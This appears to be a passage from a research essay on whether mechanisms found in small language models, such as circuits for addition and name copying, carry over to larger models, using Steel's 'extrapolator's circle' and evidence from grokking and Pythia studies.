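Biologists face the same difficulty when they infer from rats to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel analyzes it in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. To justify an extrapolation, one has to show that the two systems are alike in the respects that matter, but someone who already knew the new system well enough to show that would have no need to extrapolate. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason to doubt it is a poor alternative, because extrapolation would then be easiest to justify when one knows least about the two systems.

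His remedy is to compare only the stages where the two systems are likely to differ in ways that matter. Aflatoxins, poisons made by molds, cause cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. Researchers could not ethically test the poison on people, so they compared how the three species process it. An early stage was similar in all three. At a later stage, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better guide to humans. Comparing a late stage can be especially efficient, because differences at earlier stages often show up there.

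Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a much larger model adds numbers the same way Llama-3.1-8B does. Llama-3.1-8B represents the numbers on circles, copies them to the last position, combines them into circles for the sum, and uses those to produce the answer. Models from three families share the same main frequencies for their number circles, so checking how the larger model represents numbers is less urgent, unless it splits numbers into tokens differently. The combining step is more likely to differ. Researchers disagree about how it works even in tiny networks, and in one study extra width pushed networks from the Clock algorithm toward the Pizza algorithm.

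She could start with a later stage by copying the sum's position on the circle of period 10 from one problem to another. If the last digit doesn't change as expected, something in the larger model differs. If it does, she has learned less, because Clock and Pizza both end by representing the sum on circles. She would also need a test that distinguishes the two, such as whether the right answer's logit drops when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on a circle.

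Steel's remedy requires some access to the new system. It suits a large open model that would take too long to trace in full, but it can't be applied to a model that nobody has built. The best substitute is to compare existing models of different sizes and see which stages change, as Merullo and colleagues did with GPT-2.

A pattern that holds across model sizes can also fail when developers change how they train models. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice crops a year and at first made villagers better off. Landowners then rented harvesting machines to keep up with the faster schedule, and laborers lost wages. The project had changed the economy that the original forecast described. Reinforcement learning could likewise break a pattern that held across models trained only to predict text.

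### From grokking to language models

Small networks that grok are the clearest case of replacement, so they make a good test of how widely a finding generalizes. They differ from language models in several ways, some of which suggest that replacement is more likely in language models and others that it is less likely.

| Networks that grok | Language models | Effect on the case for replacement |
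|---|---|---|
| One short rule solves the whole task | Most tasks have exceptions | Weaker, because stored answers stay useful |
| Training repeats a few thousand examples thousands of times | Training repeats much of the text rarely or never | Weaker, because there are fewer memorized answers to replace |
| Training continues long after the network fits its examples | Training often ends while loss is still falling | Weaker, because an old mechanism may survive beside a new one |
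| The network has one task | Many tasks share the same parts | Unclear, because other tasks could preserve an old mechanism or crowd it out |
| All inputs come from a fixed table | Inputs can be longer or more complex than before | Stronger, because an old method may fail on them |
| The network answers in one forward pass | The model can write steps first | Stronger for relocation, but the small steps may stay the same |

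The table gives reason to doubt that language models will repeat the particular change from lookup to rule, but less reason to doubt that they replace mechanisms at all. Ordinary addition is an intermediate case. Its rule is exact, so a model wouldn't need to keep a lookup to handle exceptions, but a model that reads most sums only once may never have built a large lookup in the first place.

### Which mechanisms researchers study

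To trace a circuit, researchers usually need a model small enough to experiment on and a task that it already does well, so the mechanisms they study are not a random sample. Michaud and colleagues searched for units of skill in the smallest Pythia language model, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and with confidence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) covers models of up to 4 billion parameters and acknowledges that harder tasks may show different trends. It analyzes sparse autoencoder features in only one of its five models, because the other four would have required training 108 autoencoders.

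Choosing tasks that the small model can already do probably biases the evidence toward continuity, since replacement may be more common on tasks where the small model fails. Research on grokking has the opposite bias, because researchers were drawn to it for being dramatic and then looked for the settings that produce it.

Small models may also have simpler circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an experiment that kept only the connections common to all of a model's circuits for copying words of different frequencies. These shared connections retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Someone who had studied only the smallest model might have concluded that shared connections generally account for most of the accuracy.

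### Predicting behavior without the mechanism

A model's mechanism can change while its behavior stays the same. In Pythia-160M, one attention head stopped copying names and others took over, while performance stayed steady. Behavior can also change without any change to the weights. Adding one solved example to the prompt reversed PaLM's decline on several tasks. A change of mechanism matters for a forecast when the old and new methods give different answers on the relevant inputs.

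Forecasters can instead project scores directly, without looking inside a model, and this works fairly well for averages over many tasks. But it still assumes that the next model will resemble the last ones in whatever produced the trend, so it doesn't escape Steel's circle. Even an average can depart from its trend, as when Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia sizes and found that the first six fit one curve but the largest did not. Scores on single tasks can be even harder to predict, as with GPT-4's sudden recovery on Hindsight Neglect.

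Steinhardt calls pure trend extrapolation self-defeating, because one of the trends in machine learning is that trends break. When a commenter asked whether philosophical argument had predicted the breaks any better, Steinhardt replied that he hadn't claimed it was superior and would give the two approaches roughly equal weight. Knowledge of mechanisms can help anticipate breaks. Someone who had seen only Pythia-160M's falling accuracy on the Mary and John sentences would have predicted further decline. If they had also known that the errors came from heads that copy names, they could at least have asked what would happen if the model learned to suppress the repeated name.
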